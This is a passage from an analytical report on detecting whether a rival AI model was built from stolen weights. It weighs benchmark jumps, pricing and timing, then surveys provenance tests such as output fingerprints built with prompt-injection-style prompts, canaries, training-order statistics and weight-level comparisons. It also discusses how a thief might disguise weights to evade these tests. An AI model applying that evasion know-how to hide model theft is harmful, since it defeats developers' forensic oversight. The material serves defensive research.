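An unaltered copy should match the original nearly everywhere, including on tests the rival has never seen. Private tests are useful here because they are harder to prepare for than published ones. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it was level with GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 44% against 60% on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in other languages. A working copy of Opus 4.6 should have scored close to 60% on that test.

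A copy should also have the original's weaknesses. CAISI's formula predicts how often a model of a given ability should pass each task, but real models do oddly well on some tasks and oddly badly on others. If two models share these deviations more closely than unrelated models do, they may have a common origin. Kimi K3's profile looks quite different from those of its American competitors. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it led a ranking for website code but solved only about 39% of a set of very hard mathematics problems on which some American models approached 90%.

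Speed and cost are less reliable signs. A copy needs about as much computation per answer as the original, unless the thief compresses it, so a much lower price counts somewhat against theft. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a long simulated hacking exercise cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. That seventyfold difference is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek V4 Pro being a copy of Opus. But these are list prices, and a company can sell at a loss or add a large markup.

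Last, a short delay between two releases is suspicious only if the models also match closely. A thief can have a copy running within weeks, whereas training a large model from scratch takes months, but two companies working in parallel can also easily finish within weeks of each other. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5. Unless Moonshot started from someone else's weights, it must have done most of the training before it could buy any answers from Fable 5. The short delay therefore makes it unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to copying those answers, but it doesn't help to decide between theft and Moonshot's own work.

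These signs are clearest if the rival runs the copy unchanged, because further training blurs them. If the rival uses the copy only to generate answers for training its own model, the result will look much like ordinary distillation, because it is distillation with the stolen model as the teacher.

### Other causes of a real jump

The simplest alternative to theft is a larger model. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and thezvi doubted that its practical performance differed much from what one would expect at that size. More or better chips also improve a model by letting its developer train it for longer or on more data. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computation to train as GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. A company that far behind could improve its models a great deal just by getting more computing power.

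New methods can also shift a whole trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score started rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Several companies would have seemed to jump above a trend line fitted to earlier data. When unconnected companies improve at the same time, a shared method is a better explanation than a series of thefts. Sometimes the method has even been published. Moonshot, for example, had published a way of connecting a model's layers that gave the same performance with 20% less training computation, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

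Distillation can also produce a sudden gain, but it should leave gaps where the original developer blocks answers. CAISI tested the American models' hacking skills with the outer safeguards off, while paying customers use the models with them on. A distiller would therefore collect few good answers about advanced hacking, whereas a thief would get the weights without the outer safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results on cyber exploits. If a rival's model instead matched an American model on exactly the tasks that the public version refuses, theft would become a better explanation than distillation, though the rival could still have trained those skills itself.

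The apparent gain may also not be real. Z.ai ranked its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspects Moonshot of "benchmaxxing" K3, which means tuning it to well-known tests at the expense of general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but his suspicion is easy to check with private tests.

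Large jumps without theft are not rare. The best Llama model that Meta released in April 2025 scored 4 points higher on Epoch's index than its best from July 2024. A line through those two scores would predict about 139 for April 2026. Meta released Muse Spark that month, and it scored 153. A line through two scores is a crude forecast, but the 14-point gap is nearly three times the one in the example, and nobody seems to have accused Meta of stealing weights. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

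This changes the likelihood ratio a good deal. Suppose 40% of rivals holding stolen weights would release a model that jumps by two standard deviations. If luck were the only other explanation, 2.3% of honest releases would jump that far. The ratio would be about 18, and an analyst who starts at odds of 1 to 50 would end with about a 26% probability of theft. But if 10% of honest releases jump that far, for all the reasons above, the ratio is only 4 and the probability is about 7%.

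### How far behind rivals normally are

A rival usually trails the best American models by much less than three years, so a match is less surprising than it would be from a company that far behind.

A May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is closer to seven months, so the apparent size of the gap depends on which unit an accuser quotes. An earlier Epoch analysis, with data to December 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4–14 months. On hacking tasks, AISI reported a gap of 4–7 months in July 2026, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's figure for hacking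 in October was 6–7 months.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It warns that outside hosting companies sometimes run open models badly, which could exaggerate the private gap. But CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware it had set up itself and still found a gap of about 8 months.

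When a rival is only slightly behind the frontier, a sudden gain is weaker evidence of theft because the rival doesn't need to improve much to catch up. A short gap also makes theft harder to detect. If a rival steals a model that has been on sale for six months and releases the copy at once, it ends up about where its own work would have taken it. Its scores would jump clearly only if it stole something newer, perhaps an unreleased model, and used it quickly.

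### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek claimed that R1 could beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and the model reportedly cost far less to develop. Nvidia's share price fell by nearly 17%. Senior officials of both the outgoing and incoming American administrations said they were surprised, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

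Within days, people suspected DeepSeek of distillation rather than of stealing weights. Microsoft and OpenAI began looking into whether it had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said it may have. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that many people in American national security still saw China as a "smash-and-grab" operation, even though real innovation was happening there. People who hold that view will tend to attribute any Chinese success to theft.

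Much about DeepSeek was already public. Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, reporting its ambition to build human-level AI and the size of its new offices, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its abilities. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. The article lists these as missed signs and acknowledges the benefit of hindsight, but an office lease is weak evidence of how good a model will be. DeepSeek's own releases were better signs. Its V3 model came out on 26 December 2024 and scores 133 on Epoch's index, above every version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

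R1 still scored above DeepSeek's earlier trend. V2 had scored 125 in May 2024, and a line through V2 and V3 would predict about 134 for R1's release date, but R1 scored just under 140. OpenAI had made almost the same gain four months earlier, when its first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 135.8 in September 2024, up from 129.1 for GPT-4o in August. OpenAI's gain was 6.7 points, and DeepSeek's gain from V3 to R1 was 6.6. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason, so the two companies probably gained about the same amount because they had made the same kind of change.

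The other signs don't suggest a stolen copy either. R1 scored between o1-preview and the full o1, and came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, a short gap but within the range for Chinese models. Epoch's newsletter at the time described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, which would be odd for a copy, since it would need as much computing power as o1. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, which let OpenAI compare them with its own, and a thief would have had good reason to avoid that.

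No public evidence has emerged that DeepSeek held OpenAI's weights. How much it learned from the answers of OpenAI's models is still in dispute. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open models and the frontier was smallest around R1's release and has grown since, so R1 didn't begin a steady convergence.

### Stolen weights that never show

Suppose again that 40% of rivals with stolen weights would release a model that shows a jump, and that 10% of honest releases show one. Then 60% of rivals with stolen weights and 90% of honest releases would show no jump. The likelihood ratio for seeing no jump is 60/90, or about 0.67, which lowers an analyst's probability of theft from 2% (odds of 1 to 50) to 1.3%. If only 10% of rivals with stolen weights would release a model that shows a jump, the ratio would be 1, and seeing no jump would not change her estimate.

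The share of thefts that lead to a visible gain could well be low. AISI points out that people can run open-weight models on private systems where no one can monitor them, and the same is true of stolen models. A state hacking unit with a copy of an American model would have no reason to sell access to it. The unit could strip out the safeguards and use the model to find weaknesses in foreign networks, without changing the country's commercial models. A company might keep its copy internal because a public release would let the victim query it.

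A shortage of chips could also keep a rival from offering a stolen model to the public, even if the rival used it every day. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs a terabyte of memory, and a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has slightly more than that. One such server might be enough for a small research or hacking team, but a company would need thousands of chips to serve millions of customers.

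Theft is probably hardest to detect from scores when the rival uses the stolen model for research. Its engineers could have the model write code, check experiments and grade the answers of their own models in training. Their next release would still have weights they had trained themselves. If the rival's scores then rose by 14 points a year instead of 11, the extra gain over six months would be 1.5 points, well within the usual scatter.

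## Can a model's answers reveal where it came from?

A model's answers can reveal a good deal about where it came from. In published experiments on open models, the best tests identify roughly 80–98% of the models made by further training, compressing or merging a particular original, and falsely match at most 1 or 2% of unrelated models. But those experiments don't include models that a rival trained on the original's answers without ever having the weights, which is the most important case in a dispute about theft.

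A model's answers contain far more detail than its test scores. Two models can both score 70% on an exam while getting different questions wrong. Researchers look for behavioral fingerprints, patterns that are rare in unrelated models and common in copies or derived models. An output test searches for such a pattern using only the suspect model's answers.

### Names, style and refusals

The sign people often notice first, a model naming another company as its maker, is also the weakest. A model can't inspect its own weights, so it can only repeat a name that it learned in training or was given in its input. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models. Unless the operator supplies other instructions, the software adds the sentence "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" before the user's question.

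Anyone running a stolen model could change that sentence in a minute and would have good reason to, but a distilled model may pick up the wrong name by accident. Suppose that 5% of stolen models would still give the original's name, compared with 20% of distilled ones. The likelihood ratio for theft against distillation is then 5/20, or 0.25, so the wrong name should shift an analyst away from theft and towards distillation. Even a striking answer, such as Kimi K3 calling itself Claude, may therefore be evidence against stolen weights. The two rates are invented, but distilled models probably keep the wrong name more often than stolen ones do.

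Shared style is somewhat better evidence, but unreliable. LLMmap sends a model eight prompts and compares the wording of its answers with the original model's. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this earlier method on Meta's Llama 3 8B. It matched 79% of the versions that other people had trained further and 8% of unrelated models, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Among compressed models, however, it matched 33% of those derived from Llama and 56% of unrelated ones, a ratio of 0.6, so a match was weak evidence against a relationship.

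Refusals have similar problems as evidence. Companies forbid many of the same things, so unrelated models may refuse the same requests. A model trained on the original's answers can also learn its refusals without any theft of weights, and a thief can train the refusals away. An unusual refusal phrased identically in both models deserves a closer look, but an investigator would need to know how many unrelated models use the same phrase.

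### How an output test works

To run a proper output test, the investigator first chooses prompts on which the original model behaves unusually. She sends them to the suspect model and to control models she knows are unrelated to the original. She then computes a similarity score for each model, such as the share of prompts on which it gives the same answer as the original. The control scores show how often an unrelated model would score as high as the suspect.

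Suppose an analyst uses 100 unrelated models as controls, and they agree with the original on 50% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. She sets the threshold for a match three standard deviations above the average, at 62%, so a suspect that scores 71% is a match. If the scores of unrelated models follow a bell curve, about one in 740 will reach the threshold by chance.

The figure of 1 in 740 depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, because 100 controls are too few to measure such a rare event directly. If none of *n* controls reaches the threshold, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which is 3% here. Showing by counting alone that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 unrelated controls. A website may offer that many models to download, but most descend from a much smaller number of originals.

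The choice of controls matters even more than their number. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* with two models from Pythia, a family of open research models. The two were trained separately, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates. The researchers compared them using Model Provenance Testing, an earlier method that counts how often two models choose the same next word. The two separately trained models agreed 80% of the time, but one of them agreed only 77% of the time with a further-trained version of itself.

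Two Pythia models agreed 80% of the time, while control models from companies such as Meta and Google agreed with one of them at most 65% of the time. Judged against those controls, the 80% would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a coincidence. Yet neither Pythia model was derived from the other, and they agreed so often because they were trained on the same texts. This could easily happen with commercial models, whose training texts also overlap. The best controls would be unrelated models trained on very similar data, but an outsider rarely knows which models those are.

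### Shared rare mistakes

Stemma looks for wrong answers that models share, much as a teacher who suspects two students of cheating looks for identical mistakes, because two good students will share plenty of right answers anyway. Its name comes from a method scholars use to work out who copied from whom in old manuscripts by tracing shared variations in the text.

Zhang and colleagues begin with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a standard knowledge test. They ask the original model each question four times, reordering the options so that a habit of answering "B" isn't mistaken for a preference for a particular answer. They keep a question only if the original picks the same wrong option in at least three of the four orderings and an unrelated control model picks it in at most one. They then select 40 of these, favouring questions on which the original strongly prefers its wrong answer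 and the control rarely shares it. The suspect model answers the 40 questions in all four orderings, and its score is the fraction of its 160 answers that match the original's.

Choosing the questions carefully makes it much easier to tell a model's derivative from a separately trained model. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched those of its own chat version on 32 and those of Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model from the same company, on 21. On the selected questions, its answers matched the chat version's on 39 and Qwen3-1.7B's on 10.

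Their main experiment used 56 public models in seven families, each with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. It compared 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With the threshold set to wrongly match at most 1% of the unrelated pairs, Stemma matched 87.8% of the related ones, compared with 14.3% using random questions. In a second experiment, they changed how the models were run, for example by telling them to imitate Stephen Hawking, reason step by step, or read retrieved documents first. Stemma still matched 93.5% of related pairs at the same false-positive rate.

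The 1% false-match rate is a rough estimate. It is based on six false matches among 672 unrelated pairs, which are far from independent because they all come from the same seven families. The threshold also comes from the same pairs used to measure performance, whereas an investigator has to set a threshold before knowing the truth about the suspect. Even if the rate is exactly right, a developer that checks 20 innocent rivals has about an 18% chance of at least one false match. However, three of the seven families are Qwen models with similar designs and training, which makes the experiment harder than most real cases would be.

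### Prompts built for one model

Stemma searches existing questions for useful ones, whereas LLMPrint, a method from Hu and colleagues, constructs its own prompts. It uses prompt injection, which is text designed to override a model's usual behavior. Each prompt starts with an instruction to output a random word, followed by a string of characters. A computer adjusts the string until the original model is slightly more likely to output one of two chosen words than the other, and more likely to output either than anything else in its vocabulary. The difference between the two words has to be small because an unrelated model is then less likely to favor the same one.

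The full fingerprint has 300 such prompts. The investigator sends each one to the suspect 100 times and records which of the two words comes up more often. These 30,000 very short queries took about 28 minutes in the experiment. The score is the share of the suspect's 300 preferences that match the original's, and the threshold is the average of the control scores plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

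Tests of LLMPrint covered five open models with up to 8 billion weights, along with 463 versions that others had trained further and 230 compressed versions. Using answers alone, LLMPrint recognised 87–96% of the further-trained versions and 81–98% of the compressed ones, depending on the original model. It falsely matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models. When it could also use the probability of each next word, which some services reveal, it recognised 90–97% of the further-trained versions and 88–96% of the compressed ones. It missed mainly models that further training had damaged. For instance, the missed versions of one Mistral model had lost about 20% on tests of general ability, and a rival would have little use for a frontier model with that much damage.

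However, Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMPrint on their own 770 pairs, and it found only 7.1% of the related ones at a 1% false-positive rate. The way they ran it may explain part of this low rate. The full version would have taken more than 240 days on one graphics processor, so they used 100 prompts and a much shorter search for each. Many of their comparisons were also between a raw model, which continues a text, and a chat model, whose software wraps each question in extra formatting. Removing that difference raised LLMPrint's detection rate only to 8.2%, but it raised Model Provenance Testing's from 19.4% to 81.6%, so the results of Model Provenance Testing depend heavily on formatting.

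Each team designed one of the methods it compared, and each found that its own worked best. A published error rate may not apply to a new suspect, so an investigator should first run the test on models whose history she knows, in the same format and through the same kind of service as the suspect.

### Planted strings

A canary is text that a developer puts into a model's training data so that it can check later whether another model reproduces it. If the canary is a random 20-digit number, an unrelated model has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of guessing it. A suspect model that completes the number correctly has therefore had some contact with the developer's model or training data. That contact might be innocent, since the number may have leaked onto a public website. It might also come from a different theft, because a rival that stole the training data rather than the weights could train a model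 that can reproduce the canary.

In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) plant 100 ordinary news articles, instead of random strings, by training the model further on them. They train a second copy, the reference model, on other articles of the same kind. They then measure how much more probability the suspect model assigns to the exact wording of a planted article than to slightly reworded versions, and subtract the same measurement for the reference model. The remainder should be due to memory of that article.

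The test was tried on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Before anyone altered the models, it recognised 97–100% of the planted articles, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of articles the models had never seen. An unrelated model should therefore appear to remember about 5 of 100 planted articles, and an unaltered copy at least 97, so telling them apart should be easy. But because the 5% counts articles rather than models, it is not a measured rate of false accusations against unrelated models.

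A canary only helps a developer that planted it before the theft. This test also requires the suspect model's word probabilities, which a rival may not reveal.

### The order of the training data

Even if a developer planted nothing in its model, the order of its training texts may be a useful secret. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model memorises texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this palimpsestic memorisation, after parchments on which traces of erased writing remain under newer text.

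Their test works as follows. The developer takes a random sample of its training texts and notes the position of each in the training order. It measures how probable the suspect finds each text, on a logarithmic scale, and subtracts the same measurement for an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. It then computes Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the results and the positions. This is 1 if the two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* texts,

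t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

follows Student's t distribution if the suspect is independent of the training run. This gives a p-value, which is the probability that an independent model would show a correlation at least this high.

In the experiments the correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a large sample. If the correlation is 0.01, 10,000 texts give a t of about 1, which about 16% of independent models would match or exceed by chance. A million texts give a t of about 10, which fewer than one in a billion billion independent models would reach by chance.

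Unlike Stemma and LLMPrint, this test doesn't need control models to establish its false-positive rate, because the developer's shuffle provides the randomness. An independent model could match that shuffle only by luck, even if it trained on the same texts. The guarantee holds only if the shuffle was random and the records are accurate.

The test worked on more than 40 models that people had made by further training models from Pythia or OLMo, another open research family, with p-values of at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. Six unrelated models all had p-values above 0.1. The test also revealed an apparent labelling mistake. A widely used Pythia model, supposedly trained on the collection without duplicates, matched the order of the collection with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

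The paper is inconsistent about how much text this takes. Its main text gives 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo. Its appendix lists 100,000 passages for Pythia and a million for most OLMo models, each 64 tokens long, or 6.4 million and 64 million tokens in total. The paper's cost estimate is also based on 64 million tokens, so the larger figures are probably right. A test with 64 million tokens would have cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, a small model.

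The strength of the evidence also depends on the reference model. In one comparison using 20 million tokens, a Pythia reference model trained on nearly the same data gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹, while Llama 3 gave a much weaker 0.008. A closed developer might well have a suitable reference model from an earlier experiment, but outsiders wouldn't.

If the suspect's service returns answers without probabilities, the developer can estimate the probabilities by checking whether the suspect continues a training text correctly. With 3 million prompts and one answer to each, the p-value for an OLMo model was about 1 in 6,000. Getting four answers to each prompt lowered the p-value to about 1 in 1.8 million. A rival might notice millions of odd prompts from one customer, or limit how many prompts a customer can send.

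Another version of the test works on text that the suspect has already produced, so it requires no queries. The developer repeats the last part of its training run with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the repeats. With 640 tokens (roughly 500 words) from an OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.0014, but in a quarter of trials it was 0.06 or higher.

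### Derived or distilled?

The error rates above mostly describe how well a test distinguishes derived models from unrelated ones. A model distilled from the original's answers fits neither category, and none of the three main experiments measures how often the test would match such a model to the original.

Six of Stemma's 56 models are labeled as distilled, which Zhang and colleagues use to mean that a model began with the original's weights and then trained on a different model's answers. One of the six is a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers, and they count it as a relative of Mistral. A successful match there means that training on another model's answers didn't erase the Mistral fingerprint, but it doesn't show whether a student also acquires its teacher's fingerprint. *AttnDiff* (2026), which tests for origin using a model's internal values, has the same gap. It reports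 similarity of at least 0.987 between distilled models and the models whose weights they started from.

A distilled model is probably more likely to be mistaken for a stolen copy with Stemma's questions than with LLMPrint's prompts. A distiller that asks the original thousands of factual questions will collect many of its mistakes and train its own model to repeat them. LLMPrint's strange prompts are unlike anything a distiller would normally send, so the distilled model might not learn the original's responses to them. However, Hu and colleagues define unrelated models as ones trained independently from scratch, which leaves out a model trained from scratch on the original's answers.

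The training-order test may not distinguish a stolen copy from a distilled student. A low p-value rules out independence from the original's training run, but a distilled student isn't independent of that run either, because it learned from the model the run produced. If 500 words of a model's writing can contain a detectable trace of its training order, a student trained on billions of its words might inherit some of that trace. The inherited trace may be far too faint to detect, but Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't test this. Their method can still exclude one important innocent explanation, that two companies merely used the same public text, because they would have shuffled it differently.

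Research on subliminal learning suggests that a model can pick up a hidden pattern from another model without copying its weights. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes then named cats as its favourite animal, although the numbers never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably in several OpenAI models, and also in a small Qwen model.

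The effect didn't appear when teacher and student had started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If two models started from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs tends to push its weights in the direction the other's have already moved. This suggested that hidden traits could pass only between models that started from the same weights. If so, a hidden trait shared by the suspect and the original would have been good evidence of a common origin.

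Later work has weakened that conclusion. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the training texts and their order, and the size and design of the models, and found that teacher and student need not share any of them. It studied models without chat training, so it's unclear how far the result applies to commercial chatbots. It also disputes the explanation in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, because it found the effect without LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up a related trait as well as, or instead of, the teacher's own, so even the trait may not identify the teacher.

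The probability that a match indicates theft depends heavily on how often distilled models match their teachers. Stemma's published figures give a likelihood ratio of about 88 (87.8% of related pairs match, against 1% of unrelated ones). If all the innocent explanations involved unrelated models, a match would raise an analyst's odds of theft from 1:50 to 88:50, or a probability of about 64%. But if distilled models make up four-fifths of the innocent cases and 30% of them match their teacher, the average false-match rate becomes 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 1% = 24.2%. The ratio then falls to 3.6 and the probability to about 7%. If only 2% of distilled models match, the ratio is about 49 and the probability is about 49%. Choosing between these estimates requires training some students from independent starting points and testing them against their teachers, which would be fairly cheap with small models.

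Even then, a match could come from a shared open-weight ancestor and not from theft.

Developers can also plan ahead to make stolen weights easier to distinguish from distillation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to mark a teacher model's answers so that student models trained on them can be detected, and tests it on mathematics, conversation and code. If the developer adds the mark as the model produces each answer, rather than building it into the weights, a thief who runs the weights with other software won't reproduce it. A secret canary, by contrast, is in the weights, but a distiller won't learn it unless the model reveals it. Finding only the canary would therefore suggest stolen weights, while finding only the mark would suggest distillation. Finding both would be harder to interpret, since a rival might have stolen the weights and distilled the model too.

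### Who can run the tests, and on what

All of these methods need something that normally only the original model's developer has. Stemma and LLMPrint use the original model's internal word probabilities to build their prompts, EverTracer needs the planted articles, and the training-order test needs the training records. The experiments used open models, so researchers could get all of this themselves. With a closed model, the company making the accusation would also run the test, and the public would have to trust it. As a partial remedy, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose the order of some harmless part of the training data, such as Wikipedia articles, so that an independent laboratory can repeat the calculation.

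The largest models in these experiments are also small, with 20 billion weights to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Larger models seem to remember their training data better, which should help the training-order test, but nobody has established the error rates of any of these tests on frontier models.

Later training gradually weakens a fingerprint, but the fingerprint can last a long time. When researchers tested a Pythia model that had kept training for as long again after the records they used ended, the p-value was still about 10⁻⁶⁶. An OLMo model that had trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens was harder to test, and it took 256 million tokens to get the p-value below 1 in 10,000.

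Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect model's owner hasn't altered the model or its service to avoid detection. That assumption is reasonable for a company that forgot to credit an open model, but much less so for one that knows it is running stolen weights. The researchers also warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation.

Finding no match is therefore weaker evidence against theft than the published detection rates imply. If Stemma would detect 88% of derived models, finding no match would have a likelihood ratio of about 12/99 and lower the odds of a stolen origin from 1:50 to about 1:400. If the rival's precautions cut detection to 30%, the ratio would be 70/99, and the odds would fall only to about 1:70.

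## What could be settled with the rival's weights in hand?

An investigator with the weights of both models could almost certainly settle whether the models share an origin. A weight-level test compares the weights, or internal values computed directly from them. It can tell a stolen copy from a distilled imitation, and nobody has yet shown that an output test can do the same. A weight-level test doesn't reveal how the rival got the weights.

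### Why separate training runs end with unrelated weights

A developer starts by filling the model with random numbers, which training then adjusts in small steps. It is arbitrary which of a layer's thousands of internal units ends up doing which job. If someone shuffled the units and rewired their connections to match, the model would give exactly the same answers. Two companies that train on the same text may therefore end up with similar models whose units are in different places.

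Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why training doesn't sort the parts into a common order. Training moves the weights only in directions that reduce the model's errors. Shuffling or rotating the parts leaves the errors unchanged, so training doesn't do it, and the parts keep their random initial arrangement. The argument holds exactly only under idealised conditions, which the popular training algorithm AdamW doesn't quite meet, but their test still identified models that developers had trained on trillions of further tokens.

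Distillation doesn't copy the arrangement either. A teacher model would give the same answers in any arrangement, so a student can't learn the teacher's arrangement from them. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, therefore count two models as independent if they started from different random numbers, even if one learned from the other's outputs.

### Comparing two models with SELF

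Subtracting one set of weights from the other would expose an unaltered copy, but a thief can alter the copy first. Suppose a model multiplies two of its weights, 6 and 2, and uses only the result. The thief can change them to 12 and 1, and the model will behave as before. An investigator should therefore compare the product, which is still 12.

The method that Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, propose does this with whole tables of weights. It uses the attention part of each layer, which works out how much each word in the input matters to each other word. Two tables, or matrices, control this: the query matrix Q and the key matrix K. SELF combines them in two ways (ᵀ means that rows and columns change places):

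X = Q Kᵀ and Y = Qᵀ K

A thief can shuffle the rows of both matrices with a permutation P, then multiply Q by any invertible matrix C and K by the matching inverse. The model's answers don't change. The combined matrices become:

X′ = (P Q C)(C⁻¹ Kᵀ Pᵀ) = P X Pᵀ

Y′ = (Cᵀ Qᵀ Pᵀ)(P K (C⁻¹)ᵀ) = Cᵀ Y (Cᵀ)⁻¹

The disguise changes millions of weights, but X′ has the same singular values as X, and Y′ has the same eigenvalues as Y. Singular values measure how far a matrix stretches space along its main directions, and eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales the directions it doesn't turn.

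SELF takes the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers and scales each list to a standard length. That gives a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their fingerprints, and a distance below 24 counts as a match.

In the main tests, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B, every derived model was within 21 of its original and every unrelated model was more than 34 away. Compressing Qwen moved it by 0.004, and chat training moved it by 0.6. The derived model farthest from its original, at just under 21, was a version of Qwen that Alibaba had trained heavily on code. Outside the main tests, a Llama model that researchers had cut down to 1.3 billion weights came closer to escaping detection, at 23.3. When the method's designers trained a copy of Llama to escape detection, its distance stayed below 17 even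 after it had become much worse at predicting text.

Three of the test models started from the weights of Qwen or Llama models and were then trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Each was within 5 of the model it started from. A match on weights therefore identifies the source of the weights, even if a different company's model supplied the training answers.

SELF's main weakness is that it used only ten unrelated models as controls. It also chose the threshold after seeing the results. Even with no false matches, ten controls can't by themselves show that the false-positive rate is below about 26%. The wide gap between related and unrelated models is reassuring, but a serious accusation needs a better estimate of how often unrelated models would match by chance.

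### How likely is a coincidence?

Zhu and colleagues calculate that chance without needing control models. Their test pairs each internal unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the two started from different random numbers, the pairs come out in random order.

Like the training-order test, this test uses Spearman's rank correlation, here to measure how orderly the pairing is. In a layer with 10,000 units, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a *t* of about 10, which would almost never occur by chance. The test then combines the results from all the layers into one p-value.

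Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 open models that share the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in the original training. Comparing the models' answers worked much worse. By that measure, two independently trained models looked more like Llama 2 than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2.

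They also ran the control that is hardest to find for commercial models, training two OLMo models on the same data with the same method and changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the texts. The p-values were spread broadly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models. Separately trained Pythia models had looked related when researchers compared the models' answers, but weight-level tests don't seem to produce this false match.

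A thief can defeat the simple version by shuffling the units. A second version checks whether two connected parts of each layer show the same shuffle, since a thief can't easily reorder one without the other. This version isn't mathematically guaranteed to give valid p-values, but its results behaved like them on 141 pairs of independent models. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 main blocks with a newly trained one. It also works on models of different designs, and can identify which layers of a small model came from a larger one.

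No list of possible disguises is complete, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of disguises might escape their method. A clear match is therefore much more informative than a failure to find one, though a thief who didn't expect anyone to see the weights probably wouldn't have disguised them.

### The signature in a model's output layer

An investigator can sometimes test a small part of the weights without having the file. Before choosing each word, a model computes a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. It computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, perhaps 4,000 long, so it can't produce most combinations of scores. The combinations it can produce differ from model to model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found that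 one complete set of output probabilities can identify the model that produced it.

A stranger can work out the sheet by sending enough questions, and then forge outputs that lie on it. In 2025 the same researchers described a signature that is harder to forge. Nearly all current models rescale their internal numbers to a fixed length just before the last step, which puts them on a sphere. The output layer stretches and shifts the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions:

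scores = W (γ ⊙ x + β), where x has length 1

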